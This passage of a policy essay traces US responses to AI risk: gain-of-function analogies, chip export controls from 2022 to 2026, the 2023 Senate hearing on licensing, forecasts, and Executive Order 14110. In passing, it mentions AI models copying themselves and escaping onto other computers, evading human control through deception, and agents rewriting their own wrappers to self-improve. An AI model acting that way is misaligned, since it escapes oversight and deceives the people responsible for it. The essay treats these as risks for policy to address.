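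Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines shocks he calls "focusing events", which are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and become known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. Such an event has most effect where an organised group already has a remedy to promote. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act within about 17 months, but it had already been debating oil-spill bills for more than a decade.

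Undark describes a policy window for gain-of-function research that opened well before Covid. In early 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch was already arguing that a laboratory infection could start a pandemic, and that safer methods could answer many of the same questions. A series of accidents followed. In June a laboratory of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax. On 1 July six vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured storeroom on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. News then broke that the CDC had shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake.

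Lipsitch and about 20 others happened to be meeting that month in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to discuss laboratory safety. Reporters called them during the meeting. Some wanted a moratorium, but the group settled on a two-paragraph statement asking for an assessment of risks and benefits, and hundreds of scientists signed it. Opponents collected hundreds of signatures for their own statement. A few months later the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza and certain coronaviruses while it assessed the risks. Arturo Casadevall, who was at the meeting, said there was a "huge luck element".

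So the government acted within months even though nobody had died. Soares's account omits this, although Ngo remarked after his debate with Yudkowsky that opponents of the research had won a ban that did not last. The first Trump administration lifted the pause in 2017 and replaced it with review by a health department committee.

The committee was lenient and slow. Britschgi (2025) reports in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that it examined only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. One team applied in February 2022 for money to study mutations in a weakened coronavirus and was refused in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

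Kingdon's account suggests that the response to an AI shock would depend on which proposals were ready. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had detailed plans for research funding, recruitment and chip plants, but no comparable plan for restraining an American developer. A shock that year would most likely have produced more of what the commission wanted, whatever danger it revealed.

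### Gain-of-function policy after Covid

When Soares wrote in October 2022, the American rules on gain-of-function research were still those of 2017. They have changed a good deal since.

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced stricter oversight of gain-of-function research, in guidelines that had taken more than four years to develop, according to The Dispatch. Lipsitch told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he would give the guidelines an A minus, but he complained about secrecy. The guidelines never took effect. Research institutions had prepared for them to start on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

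Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the science office 120 days to write a new policy. It also set a 180-day deadline for a strategy on privately funded work, which earlier policies had not covered.

The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025 without a policy. The NIH had suspended 40 projects, but Britschgi found that almost none involved viruses. Several concerned bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright, a fierce critic of the research, accused NIH programme officers of nullifying the order by failing to report the dangerous projects they oversaw. Two advisers who had worked on the restrictions lost their posts in August. One said the arguments inside the NIH had been about how much the public would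 see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national-security grounds.

The new policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. The NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition. An independent body must review borderline proposals, with a faster procedure for work critical to national security. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

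Scientists disagreed about the quality of the new U.S. rules on risky pathogen research. Lipsitch thought agencies could apply them in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (2026) supports oversight in principle but objected that the rules' broad definitions would impede work on infectious disease.

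"Approximately nothing" therefore no longer fairly describes the American response. The pessimists also missed that a shock can change policy slowly, through politics. Trump's health secretary and NIH director, who took office five years after the outbreak, both believed that this kind of research had created the Covid virus. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposals were already there, and the election created the political conditions for acting on them.

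Still, the record supports Soares on the point that matters most for AI, because the government acted where it controlled the money. The U.S. government acknowledges in the policy that stopping privately funded research would take a new statute, and in November 2026 the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described that as a matter for future regulation or legislation. A virologist who loses an NIH grant may have to abandon the project, but a leading AI company gets most of its money from investors and customers, so a government that wants to restrain it needs a new law or an existing power that applies. The American policy also has not produced the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky had in mind.

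### Speed, strength and quality

Neither side gave a timetable for the response to an AI warning shot, but their arguments imply different things about what governments would do.

| | Yudkowsky and Soares | Their critics | Kingdon and Birkland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Almost no preparation, and years of delay after the event | Possibly weeks or months, as with lockdowns | Fast if a proposal and a legal power already exist |
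| Strength | Weak wherever powerful interests object | Sometimes drastic, even at great cost | Depends on the measures at hand and the politics |
| Quality | Poor, with errors nobody foresaw | Uneven, but better with practice | Depends on who prepared the proposals |

A quick and forceful reaction would be evidence against the pessimists' views on speed and strength, but not against their view of its quality. Yudkowsky's complaint about Covid tests was that an agency did too much of the wrong thing. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a more hopeful lesson about speed from the same pandemic, and the AI incidents of 2026 tested both readings.

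A few people attached numbers. Under Soares's post, the forecaster Eli Lifland estimated the chance that warning shots would make the difference between disaster and a good future, assuming disaster would otherwise follow. He gave 75% to at least one warning shot, 50% to safety advocates having a good plan for it, 35% to their having enough influence to carry the plan out, and 5% to the plan being enough:

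0.75 × 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7%.

Most of Lifland's pessimism is about the last factor. The other factors multiply to 13%, which is the chance he gave that a shock would come and advocates would get their plan adopted. In the same discussion, Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10%. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, because Lifland was willing to count events that frightened people about AI without accurately showing the danger that worried him most.

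In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, the AI governance researcher Siméon Campos, posting as simeon_c (2022), gave a 70% probability that national policy would have no strong positive effects if AGI arrived before 2030. A strong effect meant something like forcing laboratories to keep their most advanced models on isolated computers during training. A reporting duty or a voluntary test would not qualify.

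Campos reasoned that advocates have to change public opinion before politicians will act, especially in the United States, and that such a large change probably takes more than seven years. A focusing event is the main way to get a law faster than this, but he did not estimate how likely one was. He also worried about what governments would do once they understood AGI. He thought it 80% likely that some of them would be trying to build it if it came after 2030. For shorter timelines, he leaned against publicising the risk widely, at 60%, because the publicity might draw governments into the race sooner.

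His 70% forecast cannot yet be given a Brier score because it applies only if AGI arrives before 2030. If AGI does not arrive by then, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong.

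## Export controls on AI chips since October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most American export controls, began to require licences to send China advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. This was the first large US security measure aimed at AI, and Kokotajlo's "chip battle" had started almost eight weeks before ChatGPT was released. The measure came in the same month that Soares published his argument, without any warning shot.

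The government could move quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already let the bureau skip the usual public consultation and issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the bureau collects comments. When companies complained about the lack of notice, the bureau replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

### The government's reasons

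The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) stated that the Chinese military was using advanced chips and supercomputers to make decisions faster, run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. The Chinese state was also using AI to track its citizens and had announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030.

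The bureau had already restricted sales to China's National University of Defense Technology in 2015, because the university had used American processors in two supercomputers that US officials believed were being used for nuclear weapons work. The 2022 rule extended this kind of restriction from named buyers to all of China.

All of these reasons concern what China might do with computing power. They show that the US government saw AI as a tool a rival could use and chips as an asset to protect, much as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had a year and a half earlier.

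A year later the emphasis had shifted somewhat. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the chip rule, discussed "frontier" models and the danger that large general-purpose models could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction or help with cyberattacks. This was closer to treating AI as a hazard, but the bureau was still worried about China's models, and its rule did not stop American companies from training the same models in the United States.

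### How the 2022 rule works

Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip met both of two thresholds. The first was a processing performance of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a data rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second between the chip and other chips. Data rate matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging results.

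The bureau reviewed most licence applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them, although a licence requirement is not formally a ban.

Controls on finished chips would achieve little if China could soon make its own, so the bureau also restricted exports used to make chips. It added certain deposition machines, which lay down very thin films of metal on a chip, to the control list. It also required a licence for any item under its jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew the item would help make advanced chips at a Chinese plant.

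The controls on "US persons" apply to people as well as goods. An American who ships, services or helps to deliver even wholly foreign equipment for advanced chipmaking in China needs a licence. Earlier law mostly applied only to people who knew they were contributing to weapons. The bureau argued that China deliberately mixes its civilian and military industries, so a supplier often cannot know whether it is doing so. One member of the public pointed out that engineers might give up their American citizenship and keep working in China. The bureau answered that it had no power over immigration, but that such people should not assume they could come back.

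Because foreign plants make most advanced chips, including those that American companies design, the controls also rely on the *foreign direct product rule*. Under this rule, a chip made abroad falls under American export law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. In 2022 the bureau wrote new versions of the rule for advanced chips bound for China, for Chinese supercomputers and for 28 Chinese organisations already on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. A factory in Taiwan that uses American machines therefore needs American permission to supply advanced chips to a Chinese AI company.

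### The A800 and the 2023 revision

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, rates its A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its score on the first test is

312 × 16 = 4,992,

which is 4% above the limit. The A100 also exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit on the second test. The bureau had evidently drawn both lines with this chip in mind.

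Nvidia could keep a chip outside the controls by bringing it below just one of the rule's thresholds. Within about a month it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had a data rate of 400 gigabytes per second, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronews (2022). Nvidia said customers could not reprogram the chip to exceed the limit, which mattered because the data-rate threshold also applied to chips "programmable" to reach 600. The A800's processing performance was still 4,992. Nvidia made the same change to its newer H100, and this protected hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to Fortune (2023).

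The bureau closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-rate test. Under the revised rule, a data-centre chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more needs a licence whatever its data rate. Because companies could still avoid this threshold by buying two chips of half the size, the bureau also added a test of *performance density*, which is processing performance divided by chip area in square millimetres. A chip with a performance as low as 1,600 now falls under the strictest controls if its density is at least 5.92. A lower tier covers somewhat weaker chips, which exporters could in some cases sell after notifying the bureau.

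The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 / 826 ≈ 6.0. Cutting the chip in half would halve both numbers and leave the density unchanged.

| Chip | Processing performance | Data rate (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | controlled | controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | free | controlled |
| Half an A100 (imaginary) | 2,496 | any | 6.0 | free | controlled |
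| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | free | free |

Nvidia designed the H20 in response to the revision. The lower tier begins at a performance of 2,400 for chips of the H20's density, and the H20 falls just below that. It is poorly suited to training large models, but its fast memory makes it good at running them. Manufacturers can work out from a numerical limit exactly what they may still sell, so a chip just under the limit was always likely.

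In the 2023 revision, the bureau also extended the licence requirement to many other countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. It had learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It asked for comments on how to treat cloud computing, where a customer uses a chip without possessing it, but left that question open for another three years.

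### From a worldwide rule to case-by-case sales

In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, to the controls. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) described the purpose as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry, which is a more modest goal than preventing either and easier to check.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend chip export controls worldwide with its "AI diffusion rule". Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) describes how the rule sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain and Japan, could buy chips freely. About 120 countries faced caps on chip imports, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could buy none. The rule also placed the weights of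 certain advanced models under export control for the first time, more than a year before the government's order on two particular models in June 2026.

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the rule would keep the most advanced AI away from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would do nothing for American security.

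Companies had 120 days to comply with the rule. In May 2025, just before the deadline, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, so for eighteen months exporters had to guess which parts of the government's earlier guidance still applied.

In April 2025 the administration required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, which stopped sales to China. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

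In December 2025 President Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% share for the government. The H200 has a processing performance of roughly 16,000, more than three times the limit that the A100 had narrowly exceeded. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), the H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, which the company still could not sell to China.

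A rule of 13 January 2026 turned the announcement into law. The bureau replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, the equivalent chip from the American company AMD, and weaker chips. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the conditions. An exporter must certify that American customers have enough chips, that production for China will not take factory capacity from them, and that the Chinese buyer has adequate security procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before export. The next day Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of advanced AI chips bound for customers abroad. Because foreign-made chips must enter the country for testing, the tariff lets the government collect its share without taxing exports, which the US Constitution forbids.

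Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licence records on 19 November 2026. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the bureau had approved 879,868, or about 26%. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) gives the period as December 2025 to May 2026 and names four of the buyers: Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that "astonishing" and doubted that anyone had done a serious security review. However, Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some buyers were added to the list only after their licences were approved.

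Very few of these chips seem to have arrived. By May 2026, about ten companies had clearance but had received no H200s. In July, a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very small. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments. Part of the reason is that Chinese officials reportedly told technology companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, and pressed them to buy Chinese chips.

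### Renting and smuggling

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as data centres there rented computing power to customers in China. The rentals appeared legal because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

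Other buyers broke the law. In December 2025, the same week Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China, the Justice Department announced that it had shut down a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Mast's records include requests by Nvidia to sell through companies that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) calls possible smuggling fronts. The committee wants tighter controls, and it alleges only that the companies may be fronts.

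In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Within days the bureau issued a rule on rented computing power. This closely fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window. The bureau had asked for ideas on cloud computing in 2023, and a bill on remote access was already before Congress. The scandal made inaction harder to defend, although it revealed nothing new about data centres in Malaysia.

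The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Dividing the work among linked sites does not avoid the requirement. The rule also applies after a chip is sold, so an operator that later takes on large Chinese customers needs permission at that point, and those that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. The rule also requires licences for sending chips to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

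The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The bureau now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, although it had earlier advised otherwise. It had also supported the bill in Congress, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to restrict these rentals. When it announced the rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed the bureau to act. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale interprets this unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

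It took effect on 19 November, the day Mast published the licence records. A data centre in Malaysia then needed a licence to rent 800 H200s to Tencent, although the agency that would decide on the licence had already approved the sale of 150,000 chips directly to Tencent. Trump had defended sales of less advanced chips earlier that week as "a good thing, not a bad thing", and was in Shenzhen on the 19th to meet President Xi Jinping.

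### Agreement on the stakes, disagreement on the policy

Both sides in this dispute consider AI important to national security. Supporters of strict controls argue that every advanced chip in China adds to a rival's military potential. Huang argued for selling chips on the grounds that the United States gains if the world's AI systems run on American technology.

By October 2022, the government had reached binding acts, the highest level on the ladder of awareness, but over the next four years it kept changing its mind about what those acts should contain. Someone who correctly predicted in 2021 that awareness would be high would still have had little idea whether a Chinese company could legally buy an H200 chip in 2026.

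The reversals also make it harder to claim that the United States has securitised AI. The 2022 rule passes Floyd's test because officials named a threat, changed their behaviour and cited the threat as the reason. But in taking a quarter of the proceeds from chip sales, the government is bargaining over the threat as it might over an ordinary trade matter such as steel.

Much of the disagreement is about how soon China could replace American chips. If it can do so within a few years, controls take customers away from American companies and give Chinese chipmakers a protected market in which to improve. If it takes much longer, each sale gives China computing power it could not otherwise get.

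### Evidence on effects

The 3.4 million chips in the licence applications are probably the best sign that the controls had an effect. Companies would hardly seek so many H200-class chips, at a price that includes a 25% levy, if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful. The figure may overstate real demand, because buyers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need. The move to Southeast Asia also suggests that the controls had an effect, since renting computing power remotely was a second choice for companies that could no longer fill their own data centres with the best chips.

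The experience of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose models alarmed American investors in early 2025, supports both sides. It reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down for China. The flaw in the 2022 rule therefore mattered, because for about a year it let Chinese companies buy chips nearly as good for training as the banned ones. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's engineers also worked hard to get more out of each chip, possibly because of the shortage. If so, the controls slowed the company but also led it to develop useful techniques.

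It is harder to tell whether the controls have sped up China's own chip industry. Beijing's pressure on companies to buy domestic chips suggests that it sees the restrictions as an opportunity. But China was trying to build that industry long before 2022, and the controls on chipmaking equipment hinder that effort. An improvement in Chinese chips could result from the sales ban, older subsidies or equipment that got past the controls, and nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without the American rules.

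There is least evidence on whether the 2022 rule achieved the purpose the government gave first, which was to slow the Chinese military. The evidence on applications, rentals and training runs all concerns commercial companies. A weapons laboratory needs far fewer chips than Tencent does, and a few thousand smuggled ones might be enough. The controls could therefore have held back China's AI companies considerably while making little difference to the missile designers and nuclear scientists named in the original justification.

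## 2023: licences proposed, reporting duties adopted

The chip controls of October 2022 restrained China. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. Members of Congress no longer needed a commission to explain what a general-purpose model could do, because they could try one themselves. By May, senators of both parties were discussing how to restrain American AI companies.

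### Altman's licence

On 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and played a recording in which software imitated his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. The main witness was Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the rush transcript in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Senator Josh Hawley said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the technology had not yet reached the public.

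The senators asked about false election information, lost jobs, songwriters' copyright and the decline of local newspapers. Lindsey Graham asked how AI could change warfare, but he gave Altman one minute to answer, and Altman said the subject was far outside his expertise. Two years earlier, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had urged the military to adopt AI. The senators were worried about the models themselves, but more as a danger to voters, workers and artists than to national security.

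Altman suggested that the government license the most capable models. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific rules in plain English, Altman proposed three:

1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away.
2. Safety standards would include tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers.
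3. Independent experts would audit whether a model met the standards.

Graham liked the idea. He pointed out that a commission has to license any nuclear power plant before it is built, and that a company that could lose its licence would have a strong incentive to behave. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience, preferred the drug-approval model, in which a developer has to show that the benefits outweigh the harms. The law firm Pillsbury lists Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker alongside Graham as senators who supported a federal AI agency.

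Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as its use in elections, and thought existing regulators could enforce most of them. When Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might need a licence.

Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover everything a model might do, since the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud. Altman replied that he wanted licences for later systems, on the way to artificial general intelligence, and not for what models could do in 2023. This made the proposal easier for OpenAI to support. Congress would have found it harder to adopt, because legislators would have had to create an agency with the power to close down a business before the products it was meant to regulate existed.

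### Forecasts from the same week

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023), published on the day of the hearing, reports on a two-day exercise. The forecasting platform Metaculus ran it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose open letter that spring had called for a six-month pause in leading AI development. About 20 people took part, including experienced forecasters and specialists in AI or policy. They started from four scenarios for 2030, looked for developments that would lead to each, and then forecast policies that might affect those developments. Five or six people answered each question on average. Aldred reported the median and warned readers not to treat the numbers as authoritative.

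| Policy | Median forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | adopted in 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| Limits on computing capacity by 2027 | 15% | none |
| Restriction on access to models through programming interfaces by 2027 | 7% | no general rule |
| Compulsory software in chips to track their use by 2028 | 7% | open |
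| US-China treaty on mutual transparency about large training runs by 2030 | 16% | open |

A programming interface (API) lets software, rather than a person, send requests to a model. People had just begun to build "agents" by wrapping a language model in a program that calls it again and again, and the participants worried that such agents would rewrite their own wrappers and improve themselves. They put the chance of this at 90% without a restriction on these calls and 67% with one. Since they gave the restriction only a 7% chance, their overall estimate was

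0.07 × 0.67 + 0.93 × 0.90 ≈ 0.88.

API restrictions, along with export controls on models, were the policies they considered most promising, and also among the least likely.

The forecast on reporting is hard to score because Aldred's report does not make clear whether a duty only had to exist at some time before 2026 or had to be in force at the deadline. President Biden ordered such a duty five and a half months later. Under the first reading, the 15% forecast was therefore badly wrong, with a Brier score of (0.15 − 1)² ≈ 0.72. Under the second, its score is an excellent 0.02.

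Participants also thought an alarming event would make American limits on training compute more likely. They put the chance of such limits by 2025 at 10% in the ordinary course of events, and at 30% if a "moderate" AI catastrophe came first. They expected more change than Soares, who thought warning shots would change little, but they still considered limits less likely than not even after a catastrophe. Their definition of a moderate catastrophe was loose, requiring only a disaster that led one senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public.

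The day after the hearing, a question about Altman's proposal appeared on Metaculus, *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023), with a deadline of the end of 2025. It included California because most of the leading developers have their headquarters there. The community forecast was 10% when 43 people had contributed and 0.1% near the deadline, when 47 had. Manifold's *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models*, a copy of the question on a play-money market, was still at 21% in mid-2025, with about 20 traders.

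Neither government introduced a licence. California came closer to strict rules than Congress did. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers of large models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and set up a working group instead, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The law he signed in September 2025 is a transparency act, described in Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025). The Brier scores are 0.01 for the earlier Metaculus forecast, almost zero for the later one and 0.04 for Manifold.

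Some forecasters still thought a licensing requirement possible in April 2026, when another small market, Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models*, traded at 44% for one by 2028. Two months later President Trump signed an order that forbids federal agencies from imposing licensing or clearance requirements on AI products (Defense One, 2026).

### Promises in July

While Congress held hearings, the White House negotiated voluntary commitments with AI companies. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces from the government's fact sheet. The most important promises for security were to test models before release, partly through independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights from hackers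 and disloyal staff. The companies also promised to share information about risks with governments and to develop ways of marking AI-made content.

These commitments moved the discussion towards national security. Two months earlier, the senators had spent far more time discussing songs than biological or cyber risks. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) points out that the commitments named both risks as subjects for testing.

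The promises were also weak because they were not binding and, according to a summary on the legal website JD Supra, applied only to models more powerful than the best at the time, so the companies could keep selling their existing models. Eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and announced that an executive order was coming.

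The July announcement may also have fulfilled one of the workshop's forecasts. Participants had given a 50% chance that three of the largest AI companies would jointly commit to constrain the development or deployment of their systems before 2027. Within ten weeks, seven companies agreed to test their systems before release, which is a mild constraint on deployment, though most participants probably had a real slowdown in mind.

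### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, two days before Britain opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages in the Federal Register, and much of it covers matters such as civil rights, jobs and the government's own use of AI. The reporting duty is in section 4.2.

Biden based the executive order on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Presidents usually invoke the act to have companies fill government purchase orders first or to expand production of scarce goods. Biden's order relied on a different part of the act, which lets the government collect information from companies about the state of an industry.

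The duty fell on companies that were developing, or showed an intention to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". They had to keep the government informed about:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it from attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests, in which specialists try to make a model do dangerous things, and what the company had done in response

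Until NIST, the government's standards agency, wrote guidance on testing, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, and on whether a model could replicate itself. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the order as requiring companies to conduct red-teaming, but the order's reporting section requires them to report the results of tests they have conducted, without requiring them to conduct any.

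The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model is the clearest sign of how far official thinking had moved. It covers models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples include models that make it much easier for non-experts to produce biological or nuclear weapons, and models that evade human control through deception. Schmidt and Work had left the danger of AI evading human control out of their 2021 letter, but it was now part of a legal definition. A model that met the definition was covered even if its developer added safeguards.

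A separate provision would require American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Biden relied on his emergency economic powers for this, under a national emergency over hacking declared in 2015.

The order easily meets Floyd's test of securitisation, since the president named a threat and applied old security laws to a new problem because of it. It falls far short of the stricter 1998 standard, because filling in a government form is part of ordinary politics.

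#### Where the line fell

The order left the Commerce Department to define which models and computing clusters the duty would cover. Until then, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

A common approximation for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. The model uses each parameter in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to process one token. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes roughly four more. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about

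6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations,

which puts it just above the line.

Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, the chip that the 2022 export controls targeted, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 10,000 of these chips a whole year, and in practice more chips or more time, because chips rarely run at full speed. Probably no model of 2023 had used that much computation. The general threshold, like Altman's proposed licence and the July promises, was meant for the next generation of models.

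The biological threshold is a thousand times lower. About ten A100s running for a year would reach it, and a university laboratory might well have that many. Presumably the drafters thought that a small specialised model could help someone design a pathogen.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and capacity. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, enough in theory to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

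In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* proposed permanent reporting rules to add to the bureau's existing surveys of defence-related industries. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that companies above the thresholds would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months and then answered follow-up questions. The bureau kept the training-compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations but never finalised the rule.

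### Why reporting was easier than licensing

A president could order reports under an existing law, but a licensing agency required a new one. Durbin had reminded his colleagues at the hearing that the Senate's founders designed it to slow things down. The order fits Kingdon's and Birkland's account of how shocks lead to policy. Although no disaster had occurred, ChatGPT got officials' attention, and within a year they had used the most readily available measure.

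Licensing also requires a standard that models must meet. In October 2023 nobody could say which test results should stop a release, and Biden's order gave NIST 270 days just to write guidelines for testing. A government can collect reports without deciding what counts as safe, and it would want those reports before deciding. The order also left open the possibility of stricter rules by asking the Department of Homeland Security to recommend how to regulate or oversee models that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

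The companies had little reason to fight the reporting duties. The largest had already promised to test their models and guard the weights, and reporting, unlike licensing, could not delay a product. The industry had not agreed on licensing even at the May hearing.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, objected to the order on legal grounds. It argued that the Defense Production Act is for concrete shortages and production crises, and that Biden had stretched the law's definition of national defence to regulate a technology. The objection has some force, since the reports were about the dangers of a product and not about whether the army could get enough of it. But the Act does cover the collection of information, and the objection would have been far stronger against a licence issued under it.

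### Is training compute the right measure?

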